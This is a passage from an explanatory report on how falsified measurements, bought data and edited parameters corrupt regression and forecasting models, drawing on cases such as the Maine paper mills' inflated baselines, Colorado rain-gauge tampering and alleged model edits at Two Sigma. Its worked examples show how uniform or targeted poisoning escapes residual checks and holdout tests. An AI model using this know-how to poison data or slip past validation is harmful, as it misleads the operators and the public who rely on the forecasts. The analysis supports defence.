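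Overestimates and underestimates have unequal consequences here too. If the sulphur estimate is too high, the refinery uses extra hydrogen and energy to remove sulphur that isn't there, whereas if it is too low, a whole tank may exceed the legal limit.

These models go wrong even without an attacker. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia et al., 2026) describes how a soft sensor drifts after a change of raw material, maintenance work or a fault in a physical sensor. Collecting and analysing new samples and refitting the model can take hours or days, during which the biased estimate can affect control, production schedules and alarms.

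The use of soft sensors in alarms matters most for safety. Hazardous plants normally have relief valves and automatic shutdown systems with their own instruments, which still respond to excess pressure when the soft sensor is wrong. But an alarm that uses the soft sensor's estimate will stay silent, because the same false estimate misleads both the alarm and the controller. Relief valves also can't prevent a bad batch of diesel, which only a laboratory sample will catch.

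### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasts are inputs to the other models, most obviously those for demand, wind and solar power, so an error in one forecast can affect several models at once. Forecasting centres update their forecasts with new observations several times a day, but they retrain the underlying AI models or revise the physics-based ones much less often.

Utilities also use weather forecasts to decide when to move repair crews towards a storm. An unneeded crew costs some wages and hotel rooms, while a missing crew leaves people without power for longer. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) tested AI weather models and scored the value of their forecasts. A score of 0 means no better than knowing how often outages usually happen, and 1 means perfect. Forecasts were most valuable to a utility whose cost of preparing was about 2% of the loss it could avoid.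 For that utility, the score fell from 0.377 one day ahead to 0.302 five days ahead. Sending crews broke even at a cost of $1,546 per county per day under the central assumptions, and at ten times that if power cuts were costlier and crews restored supply faster.

### Do wrong predictions cost lives?

Müller and colleagues cite the use of regression in "mission critical" power supply as one reason for their work on poisoning. That label describes the system's importance but not how often a wrong number would get past the safeguards. The best evidence that wrong predictions kill people comes from ordinary errors in public weather forecasts.

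Shrader, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, compared deaths in US counties since 2004 with actual temperatures and the National Weather Service's forecasts from the day before. On hot days, more people died when the forecast had been too cool, while forecasts that had been too warm had no significant effect. On the coldest days, more people died when the forecast had been too warm.

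Because only errors in one direction do harm, random errors don't cancel out as they can across a lender's valuations. Shrader and colleagues estimate that nearly perfect day-ahead forecasts would save around 2,900 American lives a year, even without further warming. *Fatal Errors*, a 2023 paper by three of the same economists, estimated that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year. Both estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else deadly tends to happen on days when forecasts are wrong. That is hard to prove, although the 2023 result held up after controlling for many other features of the weather.

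A roofer who works through the afternoon because the forecast is mild has no reserve to fall back on if it is wrong. A manipulated public forecast could therefore plausibly kill people, but the manipulator would have to make it too mild, over a populated area, on a day of dangerous heat or cold. The forecasts in this study also combine several computer models with the judgement of meteorologists, who might well notice the manipulation. Practitioners interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) described a less visible case, in which women face unplanned pregnancies because contraceptives did not reach them on time after a faulty forecast. A health service can absorb that error only if it keeps spare stock.

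A forecasting error of ordinary size is very unlikely to cause a blackout by itself, so the danger to the grid is a false forecast that coincides with a more serious problem. PJM's usual error at the daily peak is about 2,600 MW on a day when demand reaches 140,000 MW. In January 2025, the eastern and Texas grids lost up to 71,022 MW to unplanned outages without having to cut off any customers. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, however, 61,305 MW of generation was unavailable in Texas and the south-central United States, according to NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards. Energy Central, a trade forum, reports that the Texas operator cut off 23,418 MW of demand and that over 200 people died.

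Grid operators had less room for forecast error during Winter Storm Fern. Power Magazine reports that they declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level, one step from cutting off customers. NERC's chief executive acknowledged that the storm was not as cold as forecast and that closures had reduced demand. ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) attributes lower demand in Texas partly to cloud cover. In a later review with FERC, the NERC chief said the winter's difficulties had brought the system "close to the edge". PJM had about 24,000 MW of generation out of service during the storm and had issued an emergency alert for 27 January. If its forecast for that morning had been 7,000 MW too low instead of too high, operators would have had to cover the difference from whatever reserves were left.

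## How can people falsify the measurements a model learns from?

The forecast errors described so far, such as PJM's during Winter Storm Fern, were unintentional, but people have also manipulated measurements. Two paper mills in Maine inflated an estimate of their electricity use, farmers in Colorado kept rain out of government gauges, and someone may have heated the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport. Only the mills' readings are known to have gone into a fitted estimate. Their meters were accurate, but the mills ran their plants abnormally while the grid operator was collecting the data.

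### Estimating electricity that nobody used

ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern states, began a programme in June 2005 that paid large customers to use less electricity at busy times. A meter can't show what a customer would have used otherwise, so the operator estimated that amount, called the customer baseline, and paid for the difference between it and the customer's metered draw from the grid. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), a settlement with a mill, gives the example of a customer with a baseline of 19 MW who draws 16 MW and is paid for 3 MW.

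For a new customer, the baseline for each hour of the day was the average draw at that hour over five business days. An average is the simplest regression model, with no inputs and only the constant b. Least squares sets b to the average of the five readings because the sum of the squared residuals is smallest when the residuals add up to zero. The readings were therefore training data, and each had a fifth of the influence on the baseline.

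The table shows an invented mill that needs about 20 MW. It normally generates 4 MW itself and draws the rest from the grid. In the right-hand column, the mill has turned its generator down by 3 MW for the five days and bought the missing power.

| Business day | Grid draw, normal running (MW) | Grid draw, generator turned down (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 16.1 | 19.1 |
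| 4 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| Baseline (average) | 16.0 | 19.0 |

Checking the residuals wouldn't expose the false baseline. The mean squared error is 0.02 in both columns, because the mill shifted every reading by the same amount. The poisoning rate is 100%, so there are no genuine records to compare the false ones with. If the mill had turned its generator down on only one of the five days, the baseline would have risen by 0.6 MW and that day would have stood out.

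After the five days the mill goes back to its normal 16 MW, but against the false baseline it appears to have cut 3 MW. The programme ran for 11 hours each working day, so at $70 per megawatt-hour the mill would collect $2,310 a day for running as usual.

The programme could correct a wrong baseline, because each day the operator blended the latest reading into it as a weighted average. If the new reading had a weight of 10% (an assumed figure), the false baseline would fall to 18.7 MW after one normal day, 17.0 MW after ten and 16.4 MW after twenty. But the operator left out any day when it accepted the customer's offer to cut demand, since an honest customer would be using less than normal that day. A customer could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely by having an offer accepted every day. This was easy because the lowest permitted offer was $50 per megawatt-hour and the market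 price was nearly always higher.

### What the two mills did

Lincoln Paper and Tissue normally drew about 16 MW from the grid. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the company, its draw rose to about 19 MW shortly before the programme's hours began at 7 a.m. on each of its five baseline days in July 2007, and fell back when they ended at 6 p.m. The draw rose because Lincoln had turned down a generator, and the replacement power cost it about $10,000.

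From then until February 2008, Lincoln offered to cut its demand on almost every working day, nearly always at the $50 minimum. It had confirmed with Constellation NewEnergy, which had enrolled it in the programme, that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. The operator paid $445,901 in all. Constellation kept 15% and Lincoln received $379,016, about 38 times what it had spent on replacement power.

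The correction still worked on the few days when it could apply. Lincoln's offers failed on seven days, five of them because Lincoln missed the deadline, and its baseline fell from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW by February.

A frozen baseline also goes out of date. In November 2007, Lincoln began testing a larger generator, which further reduced its need for grid power, and it claimed the difference as a cut in demand. According to the federal court opinion *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Silkman* (Woodlock, 2016), FERC alleged that about 40% of the payments came in December and January, after this change.

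The scheme at the Rumford Paper Company was much larger. Its mill used about 95 MW and normally generated nearly all of it on site. The consultancy Competitive Energy Services (CES) and its managing member, Richard Silkman, devised the plan. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against CES, Rumford's grid draw rose from 5–10 MW to 30–45 MW during the measured hours. The extra power cost about $120,000, and Silkman told the mill it could earn this back within a week. The grid operator paid $36,193 for the first day and had paid $3.34 million by February.

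According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the settlement with Rumford, the company's senior managers repeatedly asked CES whether the plan was legitimate, and Silkman and CES told them that it was. The operator, ISO New England, unknowingly helped to preserve the false figure by advising CES to reset the baseline to its July level when Rumford's generator failed in November 2007. FERC found that the operator didn't know how Rumford had arrived at that level.

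ISO New England's own meter data showed the mills' demand jumping at the start of the programme's day and dropping at the end. In January 2008 the operator told market participants that several of them had learned to profit from inflated baselines. Its market monitor telephoned FERC in February and sent a written referral in March. The operator also raised the minimum offer from $50 on 8 February to $121 on 11 February, so that offers would fail more often and baselines would update. Lincoln's last accepted offer was on 7 February.

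Besides the mills' cases, FERC cites three demand response settlements from 2010 to 2012, two over alleged manipulation and one over alleged breaches of a grid operator's rules.

Lincoln and CES denied that the baselines were false. CES challenged anyone to define a normal baseline for a mill whose trade with the grid changed from hour to hour. Lincoln argued that nobody had told it how to set one, and that its old generator was unreliable. The general point has some merit, since nobody can observe what a customer would otherwise have used, but it is a weak defence of these baselines. Both mills cut generation only during the measured hours, at a cost that made no sense without the later payments. FERC's staff also found that Lincoln's generator was out of service only three times between July and December 2007.

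### Penalties proposed, assessed and settled

FERC proposed penalties against the mills, CES and Silkman in July 2012. The penalties totaled nearly $26.5 million, according to vLex's *FERC Issues Orders Proposing Substantial Civil Penalties For Alleged Market Manipulation*. Subtracting the other three penalties leaves roughly $13 million for Rumford. FERC also demanded repayment of the gains, which is not included in the table's proposed and assessed amounts.

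| Party | Penalty proposed, July 2012 | Penalty assessed, August 2013 | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford | About $13 million | None, as it had already settled | March 2013: $10 million agreed but only $200,000 payable, plus $2.84 million repaid |
| Lincoln | $4.4 million | $5 million | June 2016: $5 million plus $379,016, as claims in its bankruptcy |
| CES | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | November 2020: $708,159, plus $166,841 repaid |
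| Silkman | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | November 2020: $600,000 |

FERC increased Lincoln's penalty because it judged that the company had not cooperated with the investigation. It accepted far less than the agreed penalty from Rumford because the mill was bankrupt. Lincoln had also gone bankrupt by the time it settled, so FERC had to join Lincoln's other creditors. Mainebiz, a business newspaper, reported that the unsecured claims had once totalled $9.1 million. The figures for CES and Silkman come from FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* (2020).

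Lincoln, CES and Silkman did not pay the penalties assessed in 2013, so FERC sued them that December. In April 2016 Judge Douglas Woodlock in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the cases and sent them to Maine. Judge John Woodcock ruled there in January 2019 that FERC had sued CES and Silkman in time (*Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*). CES and Silkman settled in 2020, agreeing to pay in instalments over seven years without admitting or denying the violations (Energy Bar Association, *Compliance and Enforcement Committee*, 2021). Both mills had admitted the facts in their settlements but neither admitted nor denied fraud. The settlements ended the litigation before a court could decide whether fraud had occurred.

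Rumford, CES and Silkman agreed to pay about $4.5 million in total. ISO New England had paid about $3.8 million for cuts in electricity use that the two mills never made, and had passed the cost on to customers across the region. A penalty only slightly larger than the money taken is a poor deterrent, although those involved also faced years of legal proceedings.

### Rain that the gauges missed

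A US government insurance programme for pasture pays farmers when too little rain falls, whether or not their grass grows. The Colorado Sun explains how it works. The government divides the land into squares 17 miles across, each covered by at least four weather stations. A farmer chooses two months that matter for the crop and a threshold, such as 80% of normal rainfall. The rainfall index compares an estimate for the square with its history:

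index = 100 × (rainfall in the chosen months ÷ long-term average for those months)

The policy pays if the index falls below the threshold. Coverage of $2,000 costs about $200. The government pays roughly half of that, and the farmer's share isn't due until the end of the season.

The rainfall for a square is an estimate, because the stations sample only a few points in it. Suppose for simplicity that it is the average of four gauges, which record 56, 52, 54 and 54 mm in a season when 60 mm is normal. The average is 54 mm and the index is 90, so a policy with a threshold of 80 pays nothing. If someone covers one of the 54 mm gauges so that it records no rain, the average drops to 40.5 mm and the index to 67.5, and the policy pays. The policy would also pay if the gauge were only partly covered and caught half its rain, because the index would be about 79.

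Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, who farmed near Springfield in south-eastern Colorado, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy of this kind. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado (*Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*), the conspirators covered or damaged rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017, including some that belonged to the national weather agency, to make them record less rain than fell. The conspirators had bought insurance for the spring months and had collected about $3 million by the end of June 2017. Other policyholders in the same squares may have received money for the false drought without knowing about the fraud.

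Weather staff noticed early on that storms were passing over stations that recorded no rain, and from New Year's Day 2017 technicians kept finding damaged or obstructed gauges. By the end of April they had filed more than a dozen repair tickets. But Jennifer Stark, who ran the regional weather office, told The Colorado Sun that it hadn't occurred to her or her staff that people were responsible. She had never seen another case of gauge tampering in 31 years. Her office learned the explanation when crop insurance investigators, who had found suspicious claims, contacted it. Neither group could easily have worked out the scheme alone, because the weather service had the faulty readings and the insurance officials knew who was making money from them.

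Prosecutors did not indict the two men until six years later, in May 2023. A former farmhand who had taken part in the tampering filed a whistleblower suit in December 2020 and said that it went back to at least 2010. His account of 2016 and 2017 matched the guilty pleas. The earlier dates are less certain, because he had been demanding money from the farmers to keep quiet and stood to receive a share of whatever the government recovered. Time limits on prosecution made it harder for the government to pursue other years.

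A federal court sentenced Jagers to six months in prison and Esch to two months. The "over $6.5 million" in the prosecutors' announcement combines $3.1 million of restitution in the criminal case with $3.5 million to settle civil claims. The two men admitted no civil liability beyond what was in their guilty pleas. The whistleblower had died by then, and his estate was due about $500,000.

This was input manipulation rather than poisoning, because the false readings went into a fixed formula. Only the formula's long-term average depends on past data. If the false readings stayed in the archive, they would lower that average, but with 70 years of records, one spring missing a quarter of its rain lowers it by only about 0.4%. This would work against the farmers, since a lower average makes later payouts a little less likely. Prosecutors said the tampering had created false records, but it is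 unclear whether the weather service removed them or whether any forecasting model has since learned from them.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

One false reading has little effect on an average of many readings. The Paris bets depended on the day's highest temperature, so a false reading higher than all the others determined the result by itself. A five-degree error lasting 12 minutes raises a day's average temperature by about 0.04 °C, but it can raise the maximum by several degrees.

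The Straits Times reported from the station's data that on 15 April 2026 the airport's temperature reading reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, dropped to 16.9 °C and then shot up to 21.9 °C. Humidity plunged at about the same time. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper report that draws on the French broadcaster BFMTV, adds that no neighbouring station recorded a similar change on either day. Two meteorologists told BFMTV that the jumps were hard to explain naturally, and one of them, Ruben Hallali, thought a heating device near the sensor was the most likely cause.

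The betting is suspicious too. An account opened days earlier won about $14,000 on 6 April, and bets on the second jump won about $20,000. The analytics company Bubblemaps found that one trader bet against the expected result shortly before the second jump and made 180 times the stake, which means other traders gave the bet about a 0.6% chance. If this was the same trader who made over $21,000 that day, the stake was about $120. Luck is a poor explanation for a bet placed just before a jump that no other station recorded, but nobody has publicly connected a trader to the sensor.

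According to Kennedy and colleagues, members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the first jump the same evening and later also reported the second to Météo-France. Hallali, a former Météo-France employee, reported the strange data too. His company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport. Like the Colorado policies, these pay out based on a measured number, so a false reading at the airport could affect insurance claims as well as bets.

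In its complaint, Météo-France alleges interference with an automated data processing system, an offence that carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. On 19 April Polymarket began settling its Paris bets with readings from a different airport, Le Bourget. Ta Nea reported that Polymarket made no announcement and didn't reverse the payouts. The bets no longer depended on the suspect sensor, but they still depended on a single source of data.

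On 23 April, Allyn (2026) reported in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, for the American broadcaster NPR, that the police were investigating possible tampering. A day later, Ta Nea reported that a criminal investigation was still under way. Officials had not confirmed a cause, and the airport police and the courts had declined to comment.

This case is the furthest of the three from poisoning, because the payouts depended directly on the recorded temperature. Météo-France's spokesman declined to answer further questions about the irregular data, so it is unclear whether the agency corrected the readings in its archive or whether anyone has since trained a model on them.

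### Why these numbers were worth falsifying

In each case, the rule for converting the measurement into a payment was public. Silkman could tell Rumford how soon it would recover its $120,000 because he knew how the operator calculated the baseline and what it paid per megawatt-hour. The farmers knew which months and threshold their policies used, and Polymarket's traders knew which thermometer would settle their bets. But someone who wants to bias a lender's valuation model usually has to guess how much a false record will change its estimates and how much money that will bring in.

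Each number came from only one or a few instruments. One customer's meter readings set a baseline, perhaps four stations represented nearly 300 square miles of pasture, and a single sensor represented Paris. If an estimate is the average of n instruments, an error in one of them moves the estimate by 1/n of that error, so the same false reading moves an average of 400 gauges only a hundredth as far as an average of four. More instruments don't give this protection if one person can reach many of them, as the Colorado conspirators did by driving between them.

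The people who stood to gain also had access to what was being measured. The mills controlled the generators behind their meters, so they could change the readings without touching the meters. The farmers lived near unattended weather stations. In Paris, it isn't known who was near the sensor, but the suspected method would have required only a short visit.

All of these readings stood out once someone compared them with other data, such as the mills' demand outside the programme's hours, storm clouds over a dry gauge, or the temperature at the next station. Subtler tampering might never have been found, so we can't tell from these cases how common it is. An honest mistake at a power station near Boston suggests how long plausible false data can go unnoticed. Because of a spreadsheet error, its owner, Exelon, told ISO New England from December 2014 that the unit burned only oil when starting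 up, though it burned a mixture of oil and gas. The Energy Bar Association notes that the false data led to overpayments, but the market monitor didn't begin investigating until August 2016, 20 months later. The same grid operator had caught the paper mills in about six months.

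## How can data suppliers, contributors and insiders corrupt a model?

The paper mills and the Colorado farmers falsified numbers at the point of measurement. A correct measurement can still become false before it reaches a model, because other people handle it on the way. For example, the buyer and seller of a house declare its sale price, and a clerk types it into a register. A data company buys the register, corrects what it takes to be errors and sells the cleaned copy to a mortgage lender, whose staff load it into a database. They fit a valuation model to the data, or hire an outside firm to do so, and store the fitted weights on a server. A program reads those weights whenever someone applies for a mortgage.

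Anyone along this route can change a valuation, but their reach differs. A false price in the register goes to every lender that buys the data, though it is one record among thousands in each lender's model. An employee who edits the stored weights affects only one lender, but every valuation it makes. Changes made late on the route also escape the earlier checks. A lender that screens incoming sales for odd prices will still miss an edit someone makes to the database a week later.

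### Data bought from a supplier

Investment funds buy alternative data, which is information about companies from sources other than their financial accounts, such as satellite pictures or card payment records. The buyer usually can't see how the supplier produced it. In September 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against App Annie, which sold data on mobile apps. According to the SEC (2021), this was the first time it had charged an alternative data provider with securities fraud.

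App Annie gave app makers a free tool called Connect, which tracked their downloads and revenue. In return, they gave App Annie the login details of their app-store accounts, which let it see the true figures. App Annie promised to use these figures only in a statistical model, and only after aggregating and anonymising them. The model estimated how apps were performing, and App Annie sold the estimates by subscription. The SEC's *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021) found that more than 100 trading firms subscribed between late 2014 and mid-2018, and paid more than other customers.

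The trading firms often received estimates that differed from the model's output. From 2014 or earlier, a team of engineers in Beijing looked up the confidential figures and altered estimates by hand, keeping no record of their changes. They concentrated on the apps that most interested the highest-paying subscribers. In 2017 the company added an automatic step called error-halving, which halved the gap between an estimate and the true figure whenever the gap exceeded a set percentage. For an app with 100,000 downloads and a model estimate of 140,000, subscribers would have seen 120,000. App Annie advertised that 80% to 90% of its estimates for top-ranked apps were within 20% of the actual figures, and halving brings the estimate in this example just within that range.

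Bertrand Schmitt, the co-founder and chief executive, approved both practices. He had rejected the chief data scientist's plan to improve the model itself because he thought it too slow and expensive. The chief data scientist refused to help with error-halving.

App Annie was therefore making its numbers more accurate. The SEC treated this as fraud because the company had lied about where the accuracy came from. Trading firms wanted to be sure they weren't buying inside information, and App Annie assured them that it had controls to prevent this, but the controls did not work for most of the period.

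A more accurate number can still mislead a model that someone fits to it. Least squares gives a noisy input less weight than a clean one. If the errors in the input are random, the fitted weight is the true weight multiplied by

signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

Suppose the growth in an app's downloads has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the errors in the supplier's estimates have a standard deviation of 20. The variances are 900 and 400, so the fitted weight is 900/1,300, or 0.69, of the true weight. If the supplier secretly halves every error, the error variance falls to 100 and the fitted weight rises to 0.90 of the true weight. App Annie stopped altering its estimates in June 2018, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In this example, a fund that had fitted its model to the altered estimates would then have reacted about 30% too strongly to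 each new estimate. The SEC reported no such loss, and App Annie halved only the larger errors, so the effect on real funds was probably smaller.

A fund can check the estimates it buys against the results that companies later publish, but App Annie's alterations made its estimates more likely to pass that check. More worrying, a few engineers could rewrite an estimate without leaving a record. They could just as easily have made it less accurate, for instance shortly before a company announced its earnings, though nothing in the SEC's order suggests that they did. App Annie paid a $10 million penalty and Schmitt paid $300,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

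### False news

Trading firms also buy news as data. Software scores each headline, say from −1 for very bad news to +1 for very good, and a regression model uses the score as an input to predict returns. If the weight on the score is 2%, a headline that scores 0.9 adds 1.8 percentage points to the predicted return. A false headline with the same score raises the prediction by the same amount, within a fraction of a second.

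On the morning of 7 April 2025, while share prices were falling because of new US tariffs, posts on X said that President Trump was considering pausing the tariffs for 90 days for every country except China. They attributed this to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser. The broadcaster CNBC put the report on screen without confirming it, and Reuters then repeated it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500 share index, down as much as 4.7% earlier that morning, rose to a 3.4% gain. The White House called the report fake news, and the index fell back.

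The report may have begun as a misreading of Hassett's television interview earlier that morning, so it isn't evidence of fraud. The jump also doesn't measure what automated readers did, since many people were watching the same headlines and buying. But software set to wait for a second outlet, an obvious safeguard, would still have accepted the report, because Reuters was repeating CNBC.

The false headline could also mislead a model that is later trained on it. A model trained to predict returns over the next few minutes would correctly learn that such news raises prices, but one trained to predict returns over the next hour would learn that a tariff pause hardly matters. That would be wrong, because two days after the headline the president announced a real 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose 9.5% in a day.

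### Contributors to a shared dataset

Some organisations pool their records because none has enough alone. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model owner who asks several parties for data to update an existing model. A malicious participant can include false records in its submission and spoil the model for everyone. Unlike the others, it knows which of its records are false, so it can leave them out and fit an accurate model for its own use.

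Such an attacker doesn't need to see the training data. Wen and colleagues assume only that the attacker has similar data, as a lender would from its own customers. They also point out that the owner may be able to work out the poisoning rate from the size of an update. If one contributor sends 500 records to a pool that already holds 9,500, the rate from that source can't exceed 5%. This limit is useful when the owner can identify the contributors, such as hospitals or banks, but much less useful on a website where one person can open ten accounts.

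Like most earlier researchers, Wen and colleagues tested poisoning rates only up to 20%. They said that nobody could expect to learn an accurate model above that rate, so the attack would be trivial.

Homeowners who edit the facts about their own property on a site such as Zillow are also contributors. An owner who overstates the floor area at first manipulates only the input for that house. If the house later sells and nobody fixes the entry, the overstated area and the genuine price become a false training record.

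### Why the thousandth sensor is cheap

Identical sensors share their flaws, so an attacker has to find each flaw only once. Suppose a plant has a thousand identical temperature sensors, and that finding a flaw costs £50,000 and using it on each sensor costs £1. The first sensor costs £50,001 to compromise and each additional one costs £1, for a total of £51,000. If every sensor had a different design and its own flaw, compromising all thousand would cost about £50 million.

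Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that when extra devices cost almost nothing, an attacker often does better to falsify many readings slightly than a few readings badly. An owner who notices false data may throw out the whole training set, and the attack then fails. To raise the average of the thousand sensors by 0.5 °C using only ten of them, the attacker must make each of the ten read 50 °C too high, which any operator would spot. If the attacker uses all thousand, each needs to read only 0.5 °C too high.

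Comparing neighbouring instruments, the check that cast doubt on the Paris thermometer, also won't detect a small shift across the whole fleet. If every sensor in a plant reads half a degree high, they all agree, and only an instrument of a different make, or one outside the network, will show the error.

This argument is about how much effort an attack takes, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues don't measure that effort or describe a plant where it happened. The argument also applies only to devices that an attacker can reach over a network. The Colorado conspirators had to drive to each rain gauge, so tampering with the last one took about as much effort as tampering with the first.

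### Outside trainers and automatic refitting

A company without its own specialists can send its data to an outside firm and get a fitted model back. Wen and colleagues warn that a malicious firm could alter the data or interfere with the fitting, but they cite no case of this.

The client's one good test is to hold back some records that the provider never sees and measure the model's error on them. This would reveal indiscriminate poisoning but is much weaker against targeted poisoning. Suppose a provider has arranged for the model to overvalue twenty particular flats in a city of 100,000 homes. A random test sample of 2,000 homes has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of those flats, and if it does contain one, a single bad valuation will look like ordinary error.

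The more often the owner refits a model, the less time anyone has to find a false record before the model learns from it. Suppose a false record arrives on a random day and staff take 14 days to find it. If they refit once a year, there is about a 4% chance that a refit falls within those 14 days. Monthly refitting raises the chance to about 46%, and with nightly refitting the model is certain to learn from the record. Automatic refitting also tends to mean that nobody looks at the data first. Wen and colleagues list retraining existing models and online learning, in which a model updates as new records arrive, among the developments that make poisoning a concern.

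Frequent refitting also helps the manipulator by giving faster feedback. If a model is refitted nightly, someone who can see its predictions will know by the next morning whether a false record has changed them, whereas with a yearly model they might wait months.

Frequent refitting also speeds recovery. A firm that refits nightly can have a clean model the day after it finds the problem, while one that refits yearly has to arrange a special refit or keep using the faulty model. Refitting doesn't undo decisions already made, so a quick refit helps more with a demand forecast, which is out of date in a day, than with a 25-year mortgage.

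### Two Sigma's decorrelation parameters

Someone who can edit a fitted model can corrupt it without using false data. US authorities allege that this happened at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm that manages more than $60 billion. In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged Jian Wu, a former researcher there, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and the SEC sued him the same day. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* noted that none of the allegations had been proven and that Wu was presumed innocent of the criminal charges.

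Wu built models that forecast the prices of shares and other securities. Two Sigma runs many such models together, and a new one is worth adding only if it predicts something the others don't. If two models rely on the same pattern, the firm will count it twice and buy too much of the securities it favours. Stempel reports for Reuters that the firm therefore required new models to produce unique predictions that complemented the existing ones.

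The decorrelation parameters were stored numbers that removed this overlap. A simple way to do it, which may differ from Two Sigma's method, is to subtract part of the existing forecast from the new one:

adjusted forecast = new model's forecast − k × existing models' forecast

Here k is the decorrelation parameter. Analysts can find it by regressing the new model's past forecasts on those of the existing models. The adjusted forecast is then a residual, the part of the new forecast that the existing ones can't account for. The table shows how an invented forecast of one share's return changes if someone lowers k from its right value of 1.0 to 0.2.

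| | k = 1.0 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models' forecast | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| New model's forecast before adjustment | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| New model's adjusted forecast | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Combined forecast (existing plus adjusted) | 1.2% | 2.0% |

With the correct parameter, the new model adds 0.2 points to the firm's existing forecast. With the altered one, it appears to add a full point, but 0.8 of that duplicates what the older models already predicted. If the fund buys in proportion to the combined forecast, it buys two-thirds more of the share than it should. When the share rises, the firm credits the new model with gains that came from the older models' forecasts.

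The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu changed at least 14 models that he had created or helped to create, between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the agency, these models effectively replicated other Two Sigma models, while Wu presented their forecasts as unique. The firm then relied on them more because it believed they captured returns its other models had missed.

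The alleged changes were to the models' parameters, not their training data, and came after the firm had approved and released the models. This is what NIST calls model poisoning. The allegations involve false data only in testing. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu secretly tested models on datasets that misrepresented how they would perform after release.

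### How the parameters came to be open

Two Sigma kept its models' code in a secure file called the Jar, which only its engineering team could update. According to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, the parameters grew too large for this file, so researchers began storing the larger sets in a database called celFS. Researchers and various other staff could write to that database, and could therefore change some of the numbers in the models' formulas.

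Employees raised the problem with senior management in early 2019. Several people, including one of Two Sigma's co-founders, proposed solutions, but they couldn't agree on one. In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous" to allow such access. The firm restricted access to certain engineers only after an employee accidentally overwrote several models' parameters, a mistake that staff reversed before the market opened. From then on, researchers had to request changes in writing. The SEC found that the modeller submitted some of his changes through this process, knowing that nobody would review their substance.

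An accuracy test would not have exposed the altered models, because a model that copies a good forecast is also accurate. Stempel reports that the alleged scheme began to unravel in 2023, when employees noticed that Wu's models correlated more closely with others than expected. Prosecutors allege that Wu then made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones.

### The losses, the pay and the present state of the case

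The SEC puts the harm to certain clients at $165 million or more, which Two Sigma repaid. Other funds and accounts did better than they otherwise would have, by more than $400 million according to Global Trading, so the net effect on the firm's clients was positive. This fits the arithmetic in the table, because a fund that counts a forecast twice makes larger bets, which increase both gains and losses. Neither the clients who gained nor those who lost had agreed to the extra risk.

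In a court filing quoted by ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), Wu said he was paid $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021. The authorities put his 2022 pay at about $23 million. Two Sigma later cancelled $8 million of performance grants from 2021 and 2022, but when the charges were announced it had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses for those years.

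In that filing, made in December 2023, Wu asked a New York court to make Two Sigma identify the employees who had discussed the matter with investors and journalists. He denied responsibility for the losses, blamed them on the firm's "abysmally weak controls", and said researchers commonly changed their models without approval. That case ended in March 2024, and Two Sigma dismissed him the same year.

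The SEC's findings against Two Sigma support part of his account. In early 2025 the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings, after the SEC concluded that it had taken more than four years to address weaknesses its own staff had identified. Open access makes it more believable that other researchers edited parameters too. But it wouldn't explain misleading test data or changes made during an internal investigation, if prosecutors can prove either.

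They may not get the chance. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors unsealed the indictment on 11 September 2025, and a US criminal trial can't normally begin without the defendant. The SEC's civil suit, which doesn't require an arrest, asks the court to make Wu give up his gains, pay a penalty and stay out of the investment advice business.

### Who can write to the data, and who checks

The table compares these settings with some of the valuation, lending and forecasting models described earlier. "Write access" covers the training data, the inputs and the stored model.

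| Setting | Who has write access | Refitting | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County home valuations | Buyers and sellers who declare prices; office staff | Yearly | Test on the latest tenth of sales; desk review |
| Credit scoring at large eurozone banks | Applicants; bank staff | When staff decide to refit | Data standards, which only a few banks reported applying effectively to AI |
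| Electricity demand forecasts | Metered customers; weather services | From every forecast to every few years | Comparison with actual demand the next day |
| App estimates sold to funds, 2014–2018 | App makers; App Annie's engineers | Decided by the supplier | Comparison with companies' later results, which the alterations made easier to pass |
| Trading models that read news | Any outlet or account that the software reads | Varies, but a headline changes the forecast at once | A second outlet, which may only be repeating the first |
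| Pooled or crowdsourced data | Every contributor | When new contributions arrive | A limit on each contributor's share, if the owner can identify contributors |
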